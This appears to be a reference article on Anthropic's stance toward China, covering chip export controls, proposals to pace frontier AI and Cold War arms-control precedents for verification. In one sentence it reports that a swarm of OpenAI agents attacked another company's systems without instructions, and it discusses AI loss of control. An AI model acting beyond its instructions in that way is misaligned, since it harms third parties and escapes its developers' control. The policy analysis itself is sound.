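# Anthropic's China policy and international cooperation on AI safety

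## Anthropic's two positions on China

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with colleagues. They felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take the risks of the technology seriously enough. Anthropic builds frontier models, meaning models that are among the most capable at the time, and presses governments to regulate how companies build them.

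Anthropic asks the US government to help keep the United States and other democracies ahead of China in AI, mainly by denying Chinese companies advanced chips. It also supports talks with China about the dangers of AI, and since September 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, has asked the US government to seek coordination with China on how fast AI advances.

In November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay mostly about American legislation. Summing up an earlier plan, Amodei (2026) wrote that the United States should coordinate with China to make AI safer "while also holding the line on export controls". Some readers see a contradiction, because Amodei wants help from a government whose AI industry he also wants to hold back, while others see ordinary dealings between rivals.

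### Keeping the lead

In this debate, a lead is the time by which one side's best models are ahead of the other's. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put the American lead at several months or more and set a target of 12 to 24 months. Its main reasons are that powerful AI could free authoritarian rulers from needing people to carry out surveillance and repression, as they always have, and could shift the balance between armies. Anthropic adds that a comfortable lead gives more time for safety work. Testifying for the company in the Senate, Tarun Chhabra (2025) had gone further than a fixed number of months, offering recommendations for keeping "as large of a lead as possible".

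The company's plan for getting there starts with compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. This takes very large numbers of specialized chips. For more than a decade, models have become more capable as developers have used more compute. Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a shortage slows both kinds of progress. Companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips and the machines that produce them. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 4% as much processing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026.

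Export controls are the rules by which the United States and its allies restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These rules have changed more than once. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes several rounds of tightening, in which Washington added Chinese companies and new kinds of equipment to its lists, and the withdrawal in May 2025 of a rule governing chip sales worldwide. By January 2026 the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China. Amodei wants stricter controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei asked Washington in his September essay to allow no sales of powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted it to act against smuggling and against remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips in a data center abroad.

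Even with a perfect chip embargo, Chinese developers could still narrow the gap through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This brings the model closer to the stronger one at lower cost. Anthropic blames unauthorized distillation for part of China's progress. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that the company cited the practice in July 2026 as a reason to tighten export controls. The journalist Alex Shultz (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that distillation is a commercial problem that Amodei has dressed up as a national security threat. It can be both, because copying a company's product takes business from it and can also undermine a plan that relies on a lead of many months.

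Chinese companies have also released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model. It puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. Anthropic objects to these releases on safety grounds, though its May paper says Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models for customers. The company also has a lot of money at stake. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that it was preparing for a possible stock market debut. These commercial interests don't refute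 Anthropic's arguments, but they are a reason to check them against independent evidence.

### Coordinating on safety

Amodei's support for cooperation was lukewarm at first. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he supported a government dialogue with China but was "not especially optimistic" about it. He thought AI had so much economic and military value that it was hard to imagine either side slowing down much. He made one exception, for the danger that AI systems might act on their own against human interests. He thought the two countries might manage some narrow cooperation on that danger, and perhaps more if strong evidence appeared that it was close.

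That danger is called loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a stricter definition from the International AI Safety Report, which requires that the system be outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Nothing that severe had happened when Amodei changed his emphasis in September 2026, but AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without instructions to do so. Amodei (2026) treated these developments as sufficient warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His shift therefore follows the condition he set in 2025, when he tied the prospects for cooperation to the evidence of danger.

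Amodei asks for pacing, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He considers a pause, which would halt development of more capable frontier models, neither feasible nor desirable. Under his plan, companies would first admit outside evaluators. Democratic governments and their companies would then agree on limits, and finally those governments would attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

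In a passage that Shultz quotes, Amodei writes that any slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. If the lead is six months, American companies could delay by up to six months in total before Chinese projects drew level, and any longer delay would require China to slow down as well. On this reasoning, export controls and coordination serve the same end, because the controls add months that American companies can spend on safety and an agreement removes the limit on how long they can slow down.

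Such an agreement needs verification, a way for each party to check that the other is complying. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside American companies with access much like an employee's. For China, he says only that governments should coordinate as far as possible and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously. Beijing would have to let someone inspect Chinese companies from the inside, or both sides would have to find a way to check from outside.

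### Logic, effect and language

People who argue about these positions often mix up three questions: one about logic, one about cause and effect, and one about words. Different evidence is relevant to each.

The evidence on whether the two positions contradict each other lies mostly in what Anthropic has written about what it wants and on what conditions. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy whom Stan cites, observes that Amodei admits pacing will eventually require China's cooperation and yet wants to restrict chips, computing power and models in order to slow China down. These aims are in tension, but a government can restrict a rival's supplies while negotiating with it. They would be contradictory if Anthropic wanted a lead that no agreement could ever limit. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*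 (2026) that China will not sign a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place.

It is unclear from Anthropic's texts whether it wants a permanent lead over China. The May paper refers to a "near-term" lead, but it also describes an ongoing contest with no finish line, and Chhabra's goal of a lead "as large as possible" has no natural end point. The question would be much easier to answer if Anthropic said which controls it would relax and in exchange for what.

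In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes on AI and education, finds Amodei's premises inconsistent because he treats AI as something that may escape human control when discussing safety, but as an obedient instrument of states when discussing China. The passage Bauschard quotes partly answers this objection. In it, Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk building systems that do not do what their makers intend, and that if they avoid this, they could dominate democracies militarily. But he also assumes that American companies are carefully preventing the same risk, and recent incidents at those companies make that hard to accept fully.

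Whether pursuing the lead makes China race harder or refuse a deal is an empirical question. One could happen without the other, since Beijing could spend heavily on chip factories and still sign an agreement about runaway AI systems. The mechanism behind both is what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state takes a step it considers defensive, a rival sees it as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Bauschard gives an extreme version, in which Chinese leaders see a large American lead as a sign that their chance to act is running out, and so they act while they still can, perhaps against Taiwan.

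Comparing Chinese spending and chip production before and after each round of controls would provide evidence on racing. Anthropic argues that Beijing launched its big chip programs years before the controls began. This shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have added to its efforts. Amodei acknowledged in 2025 that they might have stimulated China's chipmakers, though he expected the American hardware advantage to last for the decade he thought mattered.

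The best evidence of whether chip controls would make China refuse an agreement is what its negotiators ask for and whether they leave talks after new restrictions. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents while Washington still restricted chip sales, so the controls do not rule out every agreement. But a hotline does not slow down either side, so it provides little evidence of whether China would accept a slowdown. Public statements are even weaker evidence. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to sway American policymakers, and a Chinese reader could fairly suspect Anthropic of the same.

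Anthropic's language about China could do harm that its policy alone would not. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). He could have defended the same export rule without the comparison. Anthropic is sometimes more careful. Its May paper says that its quarrel is with the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people, and objects to the word "race" because it implies a finish line. A few paragraphs later, though, the paper describes the race for AI leadership as largely "a race for compute".

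In January 2026, Washington was loosening its chip ban while Amodei's language was at its harshest, which helps separate the effect of his words from the effect of policy. If Chinese officials and engineers responded mainly to the loosening, the words probably matter less than critics fear. The two effects are harder to separate in the reactions of September 2026. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", but the newspaper was attacking the restrictions he proposed as well as his outlook. However, China's commerce ministry cited the essay as proof of American ambitions for technological hegemony, which suggests that Beijing is willing to treat a private executive's words as a sign of Washington's intentions.

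Anthropic's warnings about China could also do harm within the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology executives promoting the idea that America must beat China at all costs, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen using the Chinese threat to argue against AI safety regulation. Anthropic supports such regulation. If its warnings make that argument more persuasive, it is helping to defeat laws it wants, regardless of how China reacts. Evidence on this would come from US legislative debates.

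### Three camps

Critics argue that Anthropic's pursuit of a lead and the way it talks about China intensify the race it says it fears. Defenders of both of its positions argue that the United States can compete with China and still reach agreements with it on dangers to both countries. Others argue that any slowdown in American AI development helps China.

Not all the critics oppose competition. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei never explains what the lead is for or how large it would need to be.

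Among the defenders, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centers in the United States, and the government to use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise urged the two governments to discuss pacing despite their rivalry. Goldstein and Salib would use restriction as leverage rather than as a fixed policy, threatening to throttle China's AI progress to obtain a mutual deal.

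President Trump took the third group's position in September 2026, when he dismissed calls for a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He had eased the chip ban in January, which shows that a person can reject any slowdown and still be willing to sell China the hardware. Amodei had already criticized that combination in a statement on American AI leadership, where he answered the claim that state regulation would hand China the lead by saying that the real risk was filling Chinese data centers with American chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly defends the compute advantage and notes that the leading safety bills mostly require disclosures from the largest companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, in part because Chinese companies would have less capable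 American models to exploit.

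## Arms control between Cold War rivals, 1946 to 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons against each other for four decades, and for much of that time they also negotiated limits on those weapons. Western governments meanwhile tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. This is the closest precedent for what Anthropic recommends toward China. It shows that the two policies can coexist, because the United States restricted its rival and signed treaties with it in the same years. It is much less clear whether the restrictions made the treaties easier or harder to get.

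*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, is the classic account of why enemies might cooperate. They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies, even informal restraint, that made war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Such cooperation does not require trust. Suppose each side keeps its bombers on a few unprotected airfields. Whoever attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground, so in a crisis both have a reason to attack quickly, even if neither wants a war. Each would be safer if the other protected its bombers, and they can agree on that while remaining enemies. Schelling and Halperin wrote of this problem, "We and the Soviets are to some extent trapped by our military technology" (quoted in Gavin, *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, 2026).

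Gavin adds that Schelling gave very different advice at about the same time. In a memo that President Kennedy read in July 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, Schelling argued that the purpose of using nuclear weapons there would be to raise the Soviet leaders' sense of risk, and that destroying targets was incidental. Gavin takes this to mean being ready to carry out a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior defense official, objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the exchange might escalate until one side launched a full first strike. American policy drew on both sets of ideas, and Gavin thinks scholars have overlooked how badly they fit together. An embargo on machine tools is a far milder way of competing than a nuclear demonstration, so whether rivals can compete and cooperate at once depends partly on how they compete.

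### An offer made from a monopoly

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes how a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, proposed giving an international authority a worldwide monopoly over the main stages of atomic energy production. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added that violators would be certain to face punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

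The two governments disagreed about who should give something up first. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, the United States promised to eliminate its stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other country was able to build a bomb. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and adding measures to enforce the ban afterwards. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its facilities and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans, under Gromyko's proposal, would have disarmed before anyone could check on the Soviets, when Washington was sending its own soldiers home and feared the Soviet army in Europe. Neither side changed its position. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan on December 31, 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,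 but the plan faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely. Molotov publicly condemned the plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether, and in November Stalin approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposals. But Stalin had started a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either.

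If Gromyko was right, better terms would not have saved the plan. The episode is still a warning to any country that hopes to use a lead to secure an agreement. The Soviet Union expected to catch up, so it had little reason to accept a freeze that would keep it behind.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreements on nuclear danger in 1963, when the United States still had several times as many warheads. In October 1962 they had come close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had sometimes taken hours to arrive.

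Both governments had already proposed better communications between leaders. According to the commentary published with the hotline agreement, a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), Moscow had included them in a plan for general disarmament in July 1962 and would not agree to them separately. That December, the United States suggested adopting measures against accidental war one at a time. The two governments signed the hotline agreement the following June. It provided for a telegraph cable from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The United States sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines despite a Western embargo on advanced technology. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the line to keep Moscow from misunderstanding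 the movements of American ships in the Mediterranean.

The hotline did not weaken either side militarily and needed almost no verification, since a dead line would be obvious. Nuclear testing was harder to agree on, and *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) traces eight years of argument about it. Khrushchev's government saw inspection as a cover for spying, while American generals and weapons scientists expected the Soviets to cheat. An informal halt to testing began in 1958 and lasted nearly three years, but the talks collapsed in 1960 after the Soviets shot down an American spy plane. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

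After the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more, and in July 1963 he withdrew the offer. Instead, he agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests, which an outsider could confuse with earthquakes, stayed legal. With no inspections left to negotiate, the negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days.

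The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race. To win the support of the American military chiefs, Kennedy promised them an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because it removed the part of the arms race that people could see. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments tacitly agreed not to publicize these leaks. China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the existing nuclear powers.

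The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements in 1963 despite a large American lead. The terms did not require the Soviet Union, the weaker side, to stay behind. It could keep testing and building weapons, and over the next decade it caught up.

### Why inspection is hard to agree on

The argument over test inspections was typical. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries seldom limit their weapons by agreement, even though an arms race costs both sides money, because inspections can reveal too much. Inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating can usually see other things too, such as where its defenses are weak. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage. Fear of cheating is an incomplete explanation on its own, according to the paper, because a country could always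 prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere.

They set this out in a model in which one state may arm in secret and another watches it. If the watching state relies only on its own satellites and spies, an agreement can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the chance λ that a round of secret arming succeeds, multiplied by the gain G from having the new weapons rather than being caught and punished, minus the cost k of the effort. The left side is the cheater's expected loss. The agreement saves S by avoiding an arms race or war, and the cheater loses its share of S if its effort succeeds and so becomes known, or if the other side detects it first, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ is slightly less than one because future gains and losses count for less than present ones.

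Monitoring has to be better when a cheater could gain a decisive advantage faster. This example uses invented values (S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2) and ignores δ. If a round of secret arming has a 10% chance of success, the agreement holds as long as the other side has at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the attempt. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to almost 88%.

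Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also give the inspecting state information that would help it in a conflict. Beyond some point, that state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more inspection than the inspected state can safely allow. In 1951, the CIA warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets.

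### Near parity and satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the numbers of long-range missiles and bombers on both sides, but the talks failed. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an interim agreement on offensive missiles, known as SALT I, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. By then each side could photograph the other's missile silos from orbit, so neither had to admit inspectors. For the same reason, the negotiators chose to count silos and submarine launch tubes, which a satellite could observe, rather than the missiles themselves.

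Satellites could verify compliance only if neither side hid things from them. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification. The Department of State's summary of the ABM Treaty also describes a promise not to conceal things deliberately and a permanent commission to handle compliance questions.

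But the balance of power had changed as well. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers, which gave it a reason to refuse even if satellites had been good enough. By 1972 it had more land-based missiles than the United States. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these limits:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
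| Silos for long-range land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes when the agreement began | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launch tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The United States accepted lower numbers partly because it was ahead in areas that the agreement did not restrict. SALT I did not cover bombers or limit the number of warheads on each missile. The encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties* notes that the United States had developed missiles with several independently aimed warheads five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The agreement stopped growth in the number of silos, which satellites could count, but both sides went on to add thousands of warheads, which satellites could not count.

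The ABM Treaty shows how officials who wanted to beat the Soviet Union came to support an agreement with it. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes people who want arms control to abolish weapons, those who want it to make the military balance safer, and those who want it to give their own side an advantage. President Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, were in the last group. They believed that American electronics would eventually produce a much better missile defense than the Soviets could build, and they wanted 12 defensive sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first stage of the system only when the vice president broke a tie. Since Congress seemed unwilling to pay for more, Laird and Packard decided to hold the Soviets to the same low level.

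When they later thought Congress might fund four sites after all, they asked for a treaty that allowed the Americans four and the Soviets one. The Soviets insisted on equal numbers. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger eventually concluded that Moscow would accept nothing else, and the treaty allowed two sites each. Laird's side won permission to continue research and some testing, along with a clause that let either country withdraw, which the United States used in 2002. A country can therefore sign an arms control treaty while hoping to win the competition later, and its rival can sign knowing this. The terms still had to be equal on paper. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan had accepted a smaller battleship fleet than the United States, but in return the Americans promised not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific.

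### A ban without inspection

In 1972, the year of SALT I, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing or stockpiling germ weapons. The United States had been a leader in the field, but Nixon had ended its offensive program in 1969 without asking for anything in return. The convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of violating it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

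The Soviet government responded by secretly expanding its program, which ran partly through an ostensibly civilian organization called Biopreparat and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. Some Soviet scientists had believed the Americans were cheating too, and nothing in the convention could have reassured them.

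Satellites were of little use for detecting work on biological weapons, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Inspectors would have needed to go inside, and the United States was uneasy about this too. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet program, conclude that in the 1990s Washington passed up a chance for routine inspections in Russia mainly to protect its own research on biological defense.

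### From the "evil empire" to the INF Treaty

Leaders can reach arms control agreements with rivals they have publicly condemned. On March 8, 1983, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in a speech urging evangelical Christians in Florida to oppose a freeze on nuclear weapons. In December 1987, he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished all of both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

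The talks were already under way, and going badly, when Reagan gave the speech. The Soviet Union was ahead in missiles of this type, and Reagan had proposed that both sides give them all up. In November 1983, when new American missiles began arriving in Western Europe, Soviet negotiators walked out. The missiles explain the walkout better than the speech does, because the negotiators had stayed in the talks for eight months after the speech. In January 1984 Reagan gave a much more conciliatory speech about the interests that ordinary Russians and Americans shared. That summer the two governments agreed to modernize the hotline, although the missile talks were still suspended. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and in early 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also restrict Reagan's plans for missile defense in space.

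Both governments also changed their minds about inspection. Intermediate-range missiles moved around on trucks, often at night, so satellites could not count them reliably. As Coe and Vaynman recount, the United States at first demanded the right to inspect any missile-related facility at any time. Then American officials considered the consequences of having Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories, and the CIA recommended dropping inspection. From 1986 they worked on a narrower plan, under which the Americans would put a sensor at the gate of a Soviet factory that made both a banned missile and a very similar legal one. The sensor would tell the two apart without showing how the legal one worked. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide disorder and incompetence. At a Politburo meeting in 1986, the head of the general staff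 complained that inspectors would see the shameful state of Soviet divisions in Europe, but the politicians overruled him.

The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet. People who favor bargaining from strength can reasonably argue that the Soviet Union gave up more because NATO had deployed missiles it could trade. Goldstein and Salib's proposal to use restrictions on China's AI industry as leverage is similar. But the deployment also ended the first round of talks, and the treaty came only after Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on the arms race, took power. With only one case, nobody can separate the effect of NATO's pressure from the effect of the change in Soviet leadership.

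The case is equally limited as evidence about language. It shows that harsh words need not prevent a treaty four years later, but Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader when Reagan spoke, never signed one with him. Reagan also took his words back in Moscow in 1988, when a reporter asked whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an evil empire. He said no, and that he had been talking about "another time, another era". Amodei can moderate what he says about China, but he cannot also offer concessions on missiles or export licenses.

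### The embargo that continued throughout

Western governments coordinated their restrictions on technology exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated in Paris from 1950 to 1994. Its members were most of the NATO countries, Japan and, near the end, Australia. They kept lists of goods that none of them would sell to communist countries without the others' consent. Besides weapons and nuclear equipment, the lists included civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and precision machine tools. China faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union for several years in the 1950s, and much looser ones in the 1980s, when the West valued it as a counterweight to Moscow.

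The two sides signed all the agreements described here while CoCom was operating, and none required the West to relax its export controls. The most striking overlap came in 1987. That spring, news broke that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls that American officials said would make its submarines quieter. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty five months later.

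Critics of Anthropic who think China cannot be expected to negotiate under an embargo have to explain this record. But the embargo varied in strictness. Western governments allowed more exceptions during the thaw of the early 1970s, when the superpowers signed SALT I, and the United States tightened its controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The INF Treaty is therefore the clearest case of a major agreement under strict controls.

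CoCom also differed from today's chip controls in two ways that matter for a deal. First, it did not stop the Soviet Union from reaching rough nuclear parity, so by the 1970s the two sides were bargaining as near equals. Anthropic wants controls that work well enough to prevent such parity in AI, and argues that a large American lead would make talks easier. Second, the goods that CoCom withheld were mostly not the goods that the treaties limited. Soviet negotiators could discuss the missiles they already had without mentioning the computers they could not buy, but Chinese negotiators discussing limits on AI training would be talking about the chips that Washington refuses to sell them.

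### How well the comparison fits AI

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) gives a fairly hopeful reading of this history. He looks at how governments checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises not to acquire the bomb, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure, although only a few countries are known to have attempted serious violations. Weaker systems did fail. International inspectors used to concentrate on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb this way, and governments then gave the inspectors much stronger powers.

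Baker considers only AI development that needs very large numbers of specialized chips. He argues that with enough preparation, the problems of checking it would be no worse than those governments overcame with nuclear weapons. Countries might not want to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. By his rough calculations, inspecting data centers would cost about as much as inspecting nuclear facilities, or less. The preparation would be considerable, since engineers would have to develop ways to check chips without exposing the data and software on them, and governments would need to start with a limited system they could expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and the superpowers accepted inspectors for intermediate-range missiles before long-range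 ones.

Baker argues that verification is possible, but says negotiations could fail for other reasons. He also notes that governments would probably accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a relatively low priority for them when he wrote.

Private companies build AI, whereas governments built and owned nuclear weapons, and this is a common objection to the analogy. But arms control has dealt with private companies before. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors spent years outside a plant in Utah that an American company ran. The bigger change is that today's AI companies also decide what to build and sell it to the public, while a missile manufacturer sold only to a government that had signed the treaty.

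Commercial value is therefore a more serious difference. Nobody lost sales when the superpowers scrapped their intermediate-range missiles, but a limit on AI would apply to products that businesses and consumers use every day. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and it is also spread widely through the economy and the armed forces. Telling the uses apart then takes intrusive inspection, which exposes unrelated secrets. AI seems to fit this description closely. The great powers had a similar problem with aircraft between the world wars. They limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not air forces, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers and Britain would not let inspectors see how poorly prepared its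 defenses were.

Software is also easy to copy. Unlike a missile that has been cut up, a deleted model may survive as a copy elsewhere, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. In this respect AI resembles biological weapons, which a country can regrow from a small sample, and the Biological Weapons Convention is the least encouraging of the Cold War cases. Baker avoids part of the problem by focusing on chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. This could cover the training of new frontier models, but it would do much less about models that already exist.

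The United States and China also have no agreed way to count what each side has in AI. SALT I worked because both governments agreed on what counted as a missile silo. The American lead in AI is an estimate in months, and people disagree about it. Chips can be counted, but a developer with better algorithms can get more out of the same number, much as both superpowers put more warheads on the same number of missiles. AI also changes faster than arms negotiators have usually worked. SALT I took two and a half years and the INF Treaty about six, both longer than the lead Anthropic has set as a target.

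Other doubts concern the Cold War itself. Gavin thinks many strategists worked from a simplistic history of arms races and surprise attacks, and he questions whether stability is always the right goal. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the status quo that American negotiators try to stabilize. He is writing about arms control generally, not AI. His conclusion seems too strong, since Laird and the Soviet negotiators also had opposing goals, yet their governments signed the ABM Treaty.

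Loss of control of an AI system may be a better subject for agreement than the military balance, because it would threaten the country that built the system as well as its rival. In that way it is closer to accidental war or radioactive fallout, the subjects on which the superpowers first agreed. But both superpowers had lived through the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 and drew similar conclusions from it. The AI incidents that changed Amodei's mind happened at American companies, and Chinese officials would have to decide how much of the companies' accounts to believe.

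## From fear of a race to a strategy of democratic lead, 2023 to early 2025

According to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic gave up an early commercial advantage by holding back Claude for about six months. The company had a working version shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that Anthropic had been unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to be the company to "kick off a race".

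In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which commits it to stricter safeguards as its models become more capable. Amodei says other companies followed within months. He hoped that a careful company could put pressure on careless ones, partly because regulators might act against companies that looked irresponsible. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, he said he did not expect this to work between the United States and China, because no law binds both countries the way one law can bind all the American companies.

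He had already been concerned about China. In the same interview he recalled telling the Senate in 2023 that open-weight models were fine up to a certain scale, and added that he did not want China to get a very powerful model, whether by theft or open release. He also said he had long believed the United States should stay ahead but had not talked about it. The change between 2023 and 2025 may therefore have been mostly in what he said publicly.

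### The entente strategy

In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the good that powerful AI could do. He expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost automatically, but saw no strong reason to think it would favor democracy or peace. His "current guess" at how to make it favor them was what he called an entente strategy, a term from a then-forthcoming paper by the research organization RAND.

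In this strategy, a coalition of democracies first gets clearly ahead in powerful AI by securing its own supply of chips, building larger AI systems quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then uses AI to become militarily superior, which Amodei calls the "stick". It also offers a share in AI's benefits, the "carrot", to more and more countries that agree to support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

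As more countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they are better off accepting the same bargain, in which they "give up competing with democracies", receive the benefits of AI and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. Amodei thinks that, if all goes well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently dominant.

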